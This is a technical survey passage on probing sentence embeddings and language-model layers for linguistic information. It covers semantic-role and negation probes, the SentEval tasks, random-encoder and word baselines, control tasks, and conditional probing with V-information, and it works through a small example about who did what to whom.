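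The cue must involve words other than the noun and verb, since random sentence vectors gave chance accuracy. In "the professor helped the student", one noun comes before the verb and one after. In "the student that the professor helped is sleeping", both nouns come before "helped". An average indicates that "that" and "sleeping" are present, which could make "before" the better guess.

This cue has little effect on the comparison. If the floor for word order is 55% instead of 50%, InferSent is still 31 points above it and ST-UNI is 38 points above.

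The role scores of SDAE, ST-UNI and ST-BI are about eight standard errors above chance, too far to be the result of guessing. The ranking of the three encoders means little, though, because it changes with the probe. Ettinger's dissertation also reports role scores for probes with one hidden layer. With these probes, SDAE falls from 63.7% to 63.4%, while ST-UNI rises from 62.3% to 64.0% and ST-BI from 63.2% to 64.1%, which moves SDAE from first of the three to last.

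These standard errors also treat the test items as independent, but many items share a noun-verb pair, because fourteen lemmas can form at most 49 pairs and the role test used only those held out from training. If some pairs are easier than others, the uncertainty about performance on new pairs is larger than 1.6 points.

### Could word order explain the role scores?

A probe might reach 62% to 64% on roles without any information about roles by treating a noun as the agent whenever it comes before the verb. Ettinger and colleagues do not report the accuracy of this rule on their data, which would depend on how often each construction occurs.

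| Construction | Example | Agent before the verb? | Patient before the verb? | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | The professor helped the student | Yes | No | 100% |
| Passive | The student was helped by the professor | No | Yes | 0% |
| Object relative clause | The student that the professor helped | Yes | Yes | 50% |

The last column assumes that the items ask about agents and patients equally often. If *a* is the share of active clauses and *p* the share of passive ones, and the rest are object relatives, the rule's overall accuracy is

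*a* + (1 − *a* − *p*)/2 = 1/2 + (*a* − *p*)/2

The rule therefore performs at chance if active and passive clauses are equally common, regardless of the number of object relatives. It would reach 63% if active clauses outnumbered passive ones by 26 percentage points, for example with 53% active, 27% passive and 20% object relatives. Items about a noun that belongs only to the sentence's other verb would shift these figures somewhat.

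InferSent's scores provide an indirect test. If the noun-before-verb rule gave 63% accuracy, a probe that recovers order from InferSent embeddings 86.4% of the time could use it to be right in 0.864 × 0.63 + 0.136 × 0.37 = 59.5% of cases. InferSent actually scored 50.1%, about six standard errors lower. The rule therefore probably gives much less than 63%, in which case it can't explain the other three encoders' scores.

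One weakness of this argument is that a probe may fail to learn a word-order rule with so many exceptions. The training labels always match word order in the order task, but here they would match only 63% of the time. The probe's hidden layer is as wide as its input, which gives it more than 5.7 million weights, enough to memorise much of a 4,000-item training set instead of learning the rule. Ettinger and colleagues released the datasets, so anyone could settle the question by counting the constructions.

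Neither the bag-of-words check nor the held-out pairs would rule out other shortcuts. The string "by the professor" indicates that the professor is the agent of some verb in the sentence, and often only one verb fits. If the embedding preserves that string, the probe could learn the pattern from other verbs in training and apply it to a new pair. BOW couldn't, because averaging word vectors loses the information that "by" comes just before "the professor". The scores of 62% to 64% might therefore reflect local word patterns as easily as partial information about roles.

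Later experimenters have controlled position directly. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) wrote sentences in sets of four, with the same noun in every combination of role (agent or patient) and position (first or second). They used active and passive sentences, relative clauses and other constructions.

In such a set, a word's position doesn't indicate its role. Linear probes still recovered roles with near-perfect accuracy on word pairs absent from training. But the probes used the internal vectors of three recent language models at a particular token, so the result doesn't show that probes would do as well on a sentence encoder's embeddings.

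### Negation and the next verb

Most of the sequence encoders did very well on negation. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that these encoders link "not" to the next verb and ignore any adverbs in between. That would explain the results without assuming that the encoders had mastered any part of composition.

This rule is always right in their sentences because "not" comes before the verb it negates, with only adverbs between them. A relative clause can't come between them because it attaches to a noun. The rule also works for "the student that the professor did not help is sleeping", where the next verb after "not" is "help".

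The rule would fail on a sentence such as "the professor did not, the student said, help", in which "said" follows "not" but is not negated, but the generator doesn't produce such sentences. Ettinger acknowledges in her dissertation that the task is still confounded with finding the next verb, and that her attempts to improve it kept introducing new confounds. A score of 99.0% therefore shows that the embedding links the negation to a particular verb, which an average of word vectors can't do, but not that it represents how negation changes the meaning.

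Ettinger and colleagues suggest two reasons why ST-BI scores lower. Each of its two encodings has only 1,200 numbers, and the backward encoder reaches the verb before "not", so it can't use the next-verb strategy. Neither reason seems sufficient by itself, because InferSent also reads in both directions and produces 2,400 numbers in total, yet it scored 97.2%. How the encoders form their final vectors may also matter. InferSent's max pooling can pick up a value from the middle of the sentence, whereas skip-thought has to retain everything until it finishes reading.

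A link between "not" and its verb may not be specific to negation. In *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024) trained classifiers to predict from one token's vector whether the sentence contained "not". They tested two sizes each of the transformers BERT and RoBERTa, and overall accuracy was between 72% and 77%.

The classifiers did slightly better with tokens inside the part of the sentence that "not" applies to than with tokens outside it, even at the same distance from "not". However, the same was true of other words and their clauses. Kletz and colleagues suggest the models may simply reflect clause boundaries.

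In the 2018 study's sentences, the negated verb is always both the next verb after "not" and in the same clause, so a probe could get every item right from either fact. Word-content and word-order scores can't show which fact the probe uses, because the problem is the limited range of sentences rather than the information available to the probe.

### Deeper probes and a small vocabulary

Using a single hidden layer also affects the role scores. Ettinger repeated the role and negation tasks with two and three hidden layers, and the role scores changed as follows.

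| Encoder | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOW | 51.3% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| SDAE | 63.4% | 69.9% | 73.7% |
| ST-UNI | 64.0% | 69.9% | 68.5% |
| ST-BI | 64.1% | 64.8% | 68.5% |
| InferSent | 50.0% | 51.9% | 50.0% |

SDAE gained 10 points, so its embeddings contain more information relevant to roles than the original probe could extract. Ettinger says it is less clear whether the embeddings encode the roles themselves, because a deeper probe can also work out the agent from word order and the form of the verb. BOW stayed at chance, as expected, because no probe can recover information lost in averaging.

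InferSent's score on negation fell from 97.2% with a one-layer probe to 94.1% with two layers and exactly 50.0% with three. The last score is weak evidence about the embedding, which still contained the information. Ettinger speculates that the probe overfitted. It may instead have failed to train and given the same answer every time, which would produce exactly 50% on a balanced test.

The two-layer probe is more informative. It worked on negation but reached only 51.9% on roles, which counts against the claim that deeper probes can always derive roles from surface information.

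Ettinger and colleagues argue that the 14-lemma vocabulary matters little for the role and negation tasks, because these test relations between words rather than the words themselves. Their argument is more convincing for the low role scores than for the high negation scores. An encoder that fails to combine these fairly common words is unlikely to do better with rare ones, but success on a few verbs in a few constructions is weaker evidence of how an encoder would handle ordinary text.

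BOW did better on word content than the averages that Adi and colleagues tested, and Ettinger and colleagues suspect that their own small vocabulary made the words easier for the probe to learn. BOW's score of 97.1% shows that a 2,400-dimensional average preserves a few familiar nouns and verbs in short sentences, which is much easier than preserving any of the thousands of words that might occur in ordinary text.

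## Ten probing tasks and the strength of averaged word vectors (Conneau and colleagues, 2018)

Averaged word vectors can preserve information about far more than 14 lemmas, even in ordinary sentences. *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced ten probing tasks built from sentences in a large corpus of books. A probe on averaged vectors identified which of 1,000 words a sentence contained 91.6% of the time. It also identified the tense of the main verb 89.1% of the time, about as often as probes on trained encoders did. The paper classes tense as a semantic task, so a high score on a "semantic" probe may require only information about which words a sentence contains.

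### The ten tasks

Each task has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences, all 5 to 28 words long. The tasks are part of SentEval, a toolkit for evaluating sentence embeddings, and later papers often call them the SentEval tasks.

| Group | Task | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length | Which of six length ranges the sentence falls in |
| Surface | Word content | Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains |
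| Syntactic | Bigram shift | Whether two neighbouring words have changed places, as in "What you are doing out there?" |
| Syntactic | Tree depth | How many levels the sentence's parse tree has, from 5 to 12 |
| Syntactic | Top constituents | The sequence of phrases at the top of the tree, such as adverb phrase, noun phrase, verb phrase |
| Semantic | Tense | Whether the main verb is past or present |
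| Semantic | Subject number | Whether the main clause's subject is singular or plural |
| Semantic | Object number | The same for its direct object |
| Semantic | Semantic odd man out (SOMO) | Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original, as when "a ploy" becomes "a spoonful" |
| Semantic | Coordination inversion | Whether two clauses have changed places, as in "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories" |

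Conneau and colleagues wanted every probe to work from the sentence embedding alone, without the word vectors that the 2016 probes also took as input. They therefore made the word-content task a choice among the 1,000 words ranked between 2,000 and 3,000 by frequency, and picked sentences that contain exactly one of them. Random guessing is right less than 1% of the time.

One drawback of the new version as a baseline for meaning is that its word list leaves out very common words like "by" and "not". A high score therefore doesn't show that an embedding preserves these words, which tests of semantic roles and negation depend on.

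None of the ten tasks requires the probe to predict which of two words comes first. The closest, bigram shift, tests only whether the word order is normal. An embedding could record the position of every word and still score poorly if the probe didn't learn enough about English to detect the swap. Bigram shift therefore can't replace a word-order probe as a control for semantic roles.

### What the words alone can predict

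The simplest baseline is a linear classifier whose only input is the sentence's length. A naive Bayes classifier learns how strongly each word is associated with each answer, using TF-IDF weights that discount words common to many sentences. A second version adds pairs of neighbouring words. The last of these baselines averages fastText vectors, the same 300-dimensional word vectors that the study's encoders take as input.

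The table compares the word-based baselines with the BiLSTM-max, a network discussed below, before and after training to translate English into French. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Majority class | Naive Bayes on words | Averaged fastText | Untrained BiLSTM-max | Translation BiLSTM-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 20.0 | 22.7 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 |
| Word content | 0.5 | 97.8 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
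| Bigram shift | 50.0 | 49.5 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| Tree depth | 17.9 | 24.1 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Top constituents | 5.0 | 41.9 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Tense | 50.0 | 77.7 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Subject number | 50.0 | 68.9 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Object number | 50.0 | 64.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
| SOMO | 50.0 | 38.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Coordination inversion | 50.0 | 50.5 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 |

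The high scores on tense and number come from redundancy. Most verbs in a sentence share a tense, and the main verb's tense is the sentence's majority tense in 95.2% of test items. Word vectors reflect tense, so their average reflects the majority tense. The scores are not due to memorised verbs and nouns, because no target word appears in both the training and test data.

The same explanation is less complete for subject number. The subject's number matches that of most nouns in the sentence in only 75.9% of test items, yet averaged vectors reach 82.1% accuracy. Verb agreement probably explains the difference, since the presence of "was" or "were" in the average is a clue to whether the subject is singular or plural.

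Averaged word vectors also do surprisingly well on the top constituents task, scoring 68.1% against 41.9% for naive Bayes. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the averages capture parts of speech. A question such as "How long before you leave us again?" must contain a *wh*-word and often an auxiliary verb, which narrows down its structure without information about word order.

On bigram shift, SOMO and coordination inversion, averaged word vectors score near 50%. Swapping words or clauses doesn't change the average. With 10,000 test items, the 54.8% on coordination inversion is still almost ten standard errors above chance, so the intact and inverted sentences must differ slightly in vocabulary. This is possible because no sentence appears in both forms. Klubička and Kelleher likewise found that averaged GloVe vectors beat random ones on every task except bigram shift.

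Naive Bayes scores 38.0% on SOMO, far too low to be the result of guessing, so it must have learned a cue that misleads it on the test set. The likely source is a rule that no word serves as a replacement in both the training and test sets. A word that is an intruder in the test set can have appeared in training only where it belonged, so the classifier associates it with intact sentences. Conneau and colleagues, however, take the similar score of the word-pair version as confirmation that superficial cues don't reveal the intruder.

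### Untrained encoders as a stricter baseline

Conneau and colleagues compared three encoders. Two are BiLSTMs, which read the sentence in both directions. BiLSTM-last keeps the final state, and BiLSTM-max uses max pooling, as InferSent does. The third is a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words in stages. They trained each encoder on seven tasks, including translation, autoencoding, parsing and entailment, and also tested each with random weights.

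An untrained encoder's only information about language comes from its input word vectors. Even so, the untrained BiLSTM-max scored 70.6% on bigram shift, only 3 points below the version trained on translation. A random recurrent network changes a word's contribution according to what came before it, so the embedding contains a crude record of position. If averaged vectors were the only baseline, one would wrongly credit training with about 23 points on bigram shift, most of which come from the architecture.

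The SOMO result is harder to explain. The untrained BiLSTM-max scored 73.3%, and six of the seven trained versions scored between 73.2% and 73.6%. The seventh, trained on entailment, scored 62.1%. Position shouldn't help because the replacement word can be anywhere in the sentence. Conneau and colleagues attribute the score to some other bias of the architecture. When tested on sentences that people had also judged, the untrained model's probe labeled 83% of them as modified, and the researchers found its errors opaque.

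A possible cause is padding, the blank symbols added to make sentences processed together the same length. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, report that the original InferSent, which has the same architecture, pooled over padding in a non-standard way. If the encoders in the 2018 study did the same, a sentence's embedding would depend partly on which other sentences were in its batch. This explanation is speculative, but the near-identical scores are reason enough not to interpret 73% on SOMO as evidence of learned knowledge of meaning.

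Wieting and Kiela extended the comparison to ten practical, or downstream, tasks such as sentiment, question type and sentence similarity. They built three kinds of random encoder on top of GloVe vectors. The simplest multiplies each word vector by a random matrix and pools the results, ignoring word order. On average, an InferSent model that they trained with corrected padding beat the best random encoder by only 1.7 points. Skip-thought did 0.4 points worse than the best random encoder, though it uses older word vectors.

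They also showed that a baseline needs as many dimensions as the encoder. On question type, averaged 300-dimensional vectors scored 81.5%, while the random projection to 4,096 dimensions scored 88.8%. The random matrix contains no information about questions, but it gives the classifier more features. A large trained encoder has the same advantage over a 300-dimensional average.

### Low word-content scores in autoencoders

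The word-content probe did poorly on autoencoder embeddings, although these ought to contain the words because an autoencoder has to reproduce its input. The probe was right for 23.3% of sentences with the BiLSTM-last autoencoder, 17.5% with BiLSTM-max and 16.8% with the convolutional network. BiLSTM-max had scored 88.8% before training.

Conneau and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder stores the words in a complex form that the probe can't easily read. For word content, they reported results from logistic regression because it consistently beat a probe with a hidden layer. The decoder is much more powerful than this probe and is trained together with the encoder, so the encoder can store the words in any form the decoder can use.

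The autoencoders' vectors may lack some words, which the decoder may guess from context, as Adi and colleagues proposed. The autoencoders also learned from European Parliament proceedings, while the probes used text from books. This difference can't explain most of the drop, however, because BiLSTMs that learned to translate parliamentary proceedings scored between 52.6% and 58.3%.

Generating a sentence from an embedding is one way to test whether words are missing from it or just hard to recover. *Vec2Sent* (2020) does this and checks whether the output matches the original sentence exactly. A match shows that the embedding contained the information, but a mismatch may be due to the generator.

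This distinction affects how to interpret other low scores. In *A Hierarchical Multi-task Approach for Learning Embeddings from Semantic Tasks* (2018), encoders trained on four semantic tasks barely exceeded 11% on word content. The paper concludes that recovering a specific word isn't useful for those tasks. But an encoder could make full use of a word and still represent it in a form that this probe can't decode.

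For the same reason, a high role score alongside a low word-content score doesn't prove that an embedding encodes roles independently of the words. The role probe might extract information about the words that the word-content probe can't. The two probes need to be equally powerful, as they were in Ettinger and colleagues' design.

### Word content and success on downstream tasks

Conneau and colleagues compared the probing scores of more than 40 embeddings with their scores on downstream tasks, using Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. Word content scores correlated positively and significantly with scores on every downstream task, while sentence length scores correlated negatively with most of them. They infer that the downstream tasks don't require especially abstract knowledge, and that encoders do better if they stop using capacity to encode length.

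During training on translation, word-content accuracy kept rising while length accuracy fell, which fits this account. But the correlation between word-content accuracy and downstream performance may come largely from two kinds of encoder, autoencoders and those trained to produce parse trees, which do poorly on both word content and most downstream tasks.

In the published scores for the eight versions of BiLSTM-max, the correlation between word content and STS Benchmark, a test of sentence similarity, is 0.71, but it falls to 0.29 without the autoencoder and the parser. For sentiment on the SST-2 dataset, the word-content correlation drops from 0.61 to 0.06. The correlation between length and STS Benchmark hardly changes, from −0.93 to −0.89. Eight encoders are too few for precise estimates, but the word-content correlations clearly depend on which encoders are included.

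A different set of encoders can reverse the pattern. In *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019) used results from an earlier study of 11 encoders and found that word content had the lowest average correlation with downstream scores (0.04) and length had the highest (0.83). They point out that Conneau and colleagues had mostly compared similar architectures.

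Embedding size may be part of the reason. Eger and colleagues found that downstream scores rise with embedding size even for plain averages of word2vec vectors. Among encoders of very different sizes, the larger ones could do better on both the length task and downstream tasks without one causing the other.

*Vec2Sent* reports that exact regeneration of the sentence predicts downstream performance better than word content does, particularly for languages with little data. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested 32 language models and found that the syntactic features a probe extracted did not predict how well the models did on targeted tests of English syntax. A probing score may therefore not predict performance even when both tests concern the same kind of knowledge.

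Scores on the downstream benchmarks give more direct evidence that these tasks reward vocabulary. Averaged fastText vectors scored 82.3% on SST-2, higher than every version of BiLSTM-max except the one trained on entailment, which scored 83.5%. Eger and colleagues called for harder tasks on which bags of words and random projections would be less competitive.

### Static word vectors in 2025

Averages remain competitive on newer benchmarks. In *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation*, Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues (2025) gave each word one fixed vector and represented a sentence by the plain average of its word vectors. They tested this method on MTEB, a collection of 56 English datasets for tasks such as classification, clustering and retrieval. The inputs are sentences rather than documents in 33 of the datasets.

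| Model | Type | 33 sentence datasets | All 56 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | Averaged static vectors | 53.7 | 43.1 |
| Wada and colleagues, 512 dimensions | Averaged static vectors | 64.1 | 52.4 |
| SimCSE | Transformer | 62.8 | 48.9 |
| MiniLM-L6 | Small transformer | 66.0 | 56.3 |
| GTE-base | Transformer | 71.5 | 64.1 |
| LLM2Vec | Large language model | 72.9 | 65.0 |

The word vectors come from GTE-base. For each word, Wada and colleagues collected 100 sentences containing it and averaged the vectors that GTE-base gave the word in those sentences. To represent a sentence, the vectors of its words are averaged. Wada and colleagues removed the few directions along which these sentence averages vary most, some of which reflected style more than meaning. They then adjusted the word vectors so that similarities between sentence averages matched those computed by GTE-base.

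The new vectors close 58% of the gap between fastText and GTE-base on the sentence datasets and 44% on the whole collection. None of that improvement requires word order. The remaining gap can't be attributed to word order alone, because GTE-base, a transformer, also adjusts each word's vector to its context and has more dimensions.

Training also changed the norms of the word vectors, and so their weight in the average, with articles and prepositions losing weight relative to nouns. A benchmark on which this helps does little to reward an encoder for preserving "by". A good MTEB score is therefore not evidence that an embedding represents who did what to whom.

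### The ten tasks on newer models

In *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour*, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2026) ran eight of the ten tasks on old and new embeddings. Averaged GloVe vectors had a mean score of 64.5% on the seven tasks other than word content, the same as SimCSE. SBERT, another transformer trained to embed sentences, scored 65.3%. Training for sentence similarity doesn't require an encoder to preserve tree depth or whether the object is singular or plural, so these scores don't rank the embeddings by quality.

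Their own encoder combines word vectors step by step along the parse tree. Its best version averaged 81.9% on the seven tasks, higher than all the others. They left out word content as an outlier, because newer models do worse on it than simple averages of word vectors and because a task with 1,000 possible answers is prone to overfitting. The first reason is a finding about the models rather than a fault in the task. Overfitting is possible, but the same kind of probe reached 89.7% on InferSent's embeddings, which are also large.

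Leaving out word content changes the ranking. With it included, the new encoder's best average is 76.8%, behind skip-thought at 77.7%, InferSent at 78.0% and SBERT-WK, an embedding derived from BERT, at 78.3%. The word-content score fell from 86.7% for averaged GloVe vectors to 44.4% once the new encoder had combined them. Its most important training task was to regenerate the text of each phrase, so the drop may be the same effect Conneau and colleagues saw in their autoencoders.

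Other researchers apply the tasks to the layers of a single model. *MoLEx* (2025) ran all ten on each layer of RoBERTa. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) translated four of the tasks into French and Chinese and recomputed labels such as length for each language.

*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) uses five of the ten tasks to test the language models OPT and Pythia, with linear probes on the last token's vector. It classes word content and length as surface tasks, and bigram shift, SOMO and coordination inversion as higher-order. This division is stricter than the original because the higher-order group contains exactly the tasks on which averaged word vectors stay near chance, and leaves out tense and number, on which they score well.

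Accuracy on the surface tasks fell from the early layers to the late ones, while accuracy on the higher-order tasks peaked around the middle, close to the layers with the highest intrinsic dimension (roughly the number of independent ways a layer's vectors vary). The same layers best predicted brain activity in people listening to stories. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the middle layers build abstract representations of meaning, and that this is why those representations resemble the brain's.

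The 2018 baselines are a reason for some caution about the word "higher-order". Naive Bayes on word pairs gets 63.8% on bigram shift, and a BiLSTM-max with random weights gets between 68% and 74% on all three tasks. The rise from early to middle layers is better evidence of abstraction than any single score, because the probes test every layer on data with the same cues. Running the probes on OPT and Pythia with random weights would show how much of that rise comes from training.

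## Subtracting a word baseline or conditioning on it (Hewitt and colleagues, 2019 to 2021)

The studies so far mostly compared an encoder's score with a baseline's. On subject number, for example, averaged word vectors scored 82.1% and the translation encoder 90.3%, so the encoder seems to add about 8 points. But it might have added more than that while losing some of what the word vectors contained, and subtracting the scores would show only the net difference.

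Two papers from Stanford address this problem. One measures how well a probe can do by memorising words, and the other gives the baseline to the probe along with the representation. Both mainly probe the vectors of single words in context, but the methods can be adapted to sentence embeddings.

### Random labels for words

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe succeeds because the representation encodes the property or just because the probe learned the task from its training labels. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe receives the vector of one word in a sentence and chooses among 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

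To build a control task, Hewitt and colleagues gave each distinct word a random tag, with about the same tag frequencies as in real text. Every occurrence of "help" therefore had the same tag, whatever the sentence. They trained the same kind of probe on these tags and tested it on new sentences. Since the tags have nothing to do with grammar, the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones.

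The vectors came from the first layer of ELMo, a language model that runs two LSTM layers in each direction over a layer of word vectors.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

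Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 on random ones, so the extra capacity mostly helped the probe memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units removed much of that capacity with almost no loss of accuracy on real tags. Dropout, a common method of restraining probes and one that Adi and colleagues also used, did not reliably raise selectivity.

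Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer scored 96.6% on real tags, barely more than the 96.3% for a probe on an untrained network with the same word vectors. On random tags, the second-layer probe scored about 65% and the untrained-network probe about 76%. Words are harder to identify from the second layer, so its probe probably relied more on something other than word identity to reach nearly the same accuracy on real tags.

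### What control accuracy measures

Control tasks are based on the assumption that no representation can contain random labels, so the probe must have learned them by itself. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running the part-of-speech control task on GPT-2 with its trained weights and again with random weights. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it should have stayed about the same. With random weights, it fell from 69.6% to 45.7% for a probe with hidden layers and from 48.8% to 35.8% for logistic regression.

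They also tried a prompting probe, which learns a series of vectors to place before the sentence so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag. It had the lowest selectivity of the three probes, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for logistic regression. Yet it learned the least by itself when tested with real tags on a randomly weighted GPT-2. It scored 13.1%, barely above the 12.6% for always guessing the most common tag, while the probe with hidden layers reached 47.9%.

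The objection is sound, because a probe can't memorise a tag for "help" unless it can identify the word from its vector. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the representation, so it is a poor measure of the probe's own contribution. It is still useful for measuring how easily the probe could exploit word identity, and Hewitt and Liang use it this way when they compare layers.

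Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to selectivity for another reason. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing the most selective probe means choosing one that is bad at memorising, but memorising words is part of knowing a language.

The data can also make selectivity hard to interpret. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, omits control tasks because no word in its test set appears in training, so there is nothing to memorise. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), control scores fell below zero on tasks with a similar split, so selectivity was higher than the score on the real task. The same paper reports negative selectivity for two syntactic properties, a word's depth in the parse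 tree and the length of its link to the word it depends on. The vectors contained information about both properties, but a word's identity was easier to decode.

### Giving the baseline to the probe

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, compare two ways of using a baseline. Let *R* be the representation under study, *B* the baseline representation, and Perf the performance of a probe trained on whatever stands in the brackets. The usual comparison, which they call baselined probing, is

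Perf(*R*) − Perf(*B*)

Their alternative, conditional probing, is

Perf([*B*; *R*]) − Perf([*B*; **0**])

Here [*B*; *R*] is the vectors *B* and *R* joined end to end, and **0** is a vector of zeros that takes the place of *R* without adding information.

The difference matters when *R* and *B* contain different parts of the answer. "Help" is a verb in "professors help students" and a noun in "students need help". Suppose *B* identifies the word and *R* records only whether the word departs from its usual part of speech in this sentence. A probe on *R* alone would do badly because it can't tell nouns from verbs. Subtraction would therefore give a negative result, while conditional probing would give a positive one because *R* supplies the exceptions that *B* lacks.

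### Information that a given probe can use

Conditional probing has a theoretical basis in V-information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. V-information measures how much an input helps predict an answer when the predictor must come from a chosen set of functions, V. This set might contain all log-linear models, which are linear classifiers that output probabilities, or all networks of a certain size.

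The starting point is V-entropy, the lowest average penalty that any function in V can achieve. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 bits for a correct answer given with certainty and 1 bit for a fifty-fifty guess. In symbols,

*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *R*) = inf E[−log₂ *f*[*R*](*Y*)], over all *f* in V

where *Y* is the answer, *f*[*R*](*Y*) is the probability that *f* assigns to it after seeing *R*, and inf is the lowest value the functions can reach or approach. V-information is the reduction in V-entropy from seeing *R*:

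*I*ᵥ(*R* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *R*)

The functions in V must be able to ignore their input, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, it equals Shannon's mutual information. Hewitt and colleagues extended the definition to several inputs:

*I*ᵥ(*R* → *Y* | *B*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*, *R*)

Conditional probing estimates this quantity if Perf is the negative of the average penalty on test data. Baselined probing estimates *I*ᵥ(*R* → *Y*) − *I*ᵥ(*B* → *Y*).

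### Part of speech in ELMo and RoBERTa

Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo with log-linear probes. The baseline was ELMo's own layer of word vectors, which do not depend on context. For sentiment, a property of the whole sentence, they averaged the word vectors first. All values are in bits.

| Property | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
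|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, English tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Subtracting the word baseline leaves the second layer with 0.04 bits less information than the first about the 17 part-of-speech tags. Conditioning on the baseline reduces the gap to 0.02 bits, so the word itself supplies part of the information that the second layer seemed to lack.

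In theory, a conditional figure can't be lower than the baselined one, because a probe that receives both inputs can ignore *B*. The first-layer sentiment result, with a conditional figure of 0.17 and a baselined figure of 0.18, must therefore be due to estimation error, so differences of 0.01 elsewhere in the table deserve little weight.

The effect was clearer in RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers above its word embeddings. Subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers. Conditioning showed that only the information already in the word embeddings decays, and that the rest lasts into much deeper layers. Conditioning also reduced the differences between layers for grammatical relations, but changed nothing for named entities and sentiment.

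A gain in bits is also hard to judge without knowing the largest possible gain. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a gain of 0.2 bits could remove nearly all the uncertainty that remains once the word is known. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore adds a ceiling, the best prediction possible from the full input, and divides the gain by the distance from baseline to ceiling.

In one of Garg's experiments, a transformer combined the results of simulated studies into a single estimate. When the simulated data became noisier, the conditional gain (here in explained variance) fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The available gain also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the transformer captured about 95% of it in both cases, so the lower conditional gain did not mean that the representation had deteriorated.

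### The four sentences in bits

The sentences about the professor and the student show how much the result depends on the method and the probe. Let *Y* be whether the professor is the agent, and assume the four sentences are equally likely, so that *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is 1 bit. Let the baseline *B* record only whether "professor" comes before the verb, and let the representation *R* record only whether the sentence is passive. For these sentences, *R* contains the same information as a bag-of-words average, since "was" and "by" reveal the passive and averaging removes the word order.

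Neither word order nor voice alone gives any information about the role, so *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*) and *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *R*) are both 1 bit. Subtraction therefore gives

(1 − 1) − (1 − 1) = 0 bits

Conditioning gives a different answer if the probe can combine its inputs. A network with a hidden layer can learn the exclusive or of word order and voice, and by increasing its weights it can push the probability of each correct answer as close to 1 as one likes. So *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*, *R*) is 0, and

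*I*ᵥ(*R* → *Y* | *B*) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

A log-linear probe instead computes a score *z* = *w*₁*B* + *w*₂*R* + *c* and converts it into a probability of "yes", 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With *B* and *R* coded as 0 or 1, the scores are as follows.

| Sentence | *B* | *R* | Score | Professor is the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The professor helped the student | 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *c* | Yes |
| The student was helped by the professor | 0 | 1 | *w*₂ + *c* | Yes |
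| The student helped the professor | 0 | 0 | *c* | No |
| The professor was helped by the student | 1 | 1 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *c* | No |

The two "yes" scores and the two "no" scores both sum to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c*, so the probe can't raise one sum without raising the other.

To find the lowest penalty, let the margin *m* be *z* for a "yes" sentence and −*z* for a "no" sentence, so that a positive margin means a correct answer. The penalty is log₂(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The four margins sum to zero and the penalty is convex in *m*, so the average penalty is at least its value at *m* = 0, which is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The best log-linear probe gives every sentence a probability of 50%, and conditioning gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

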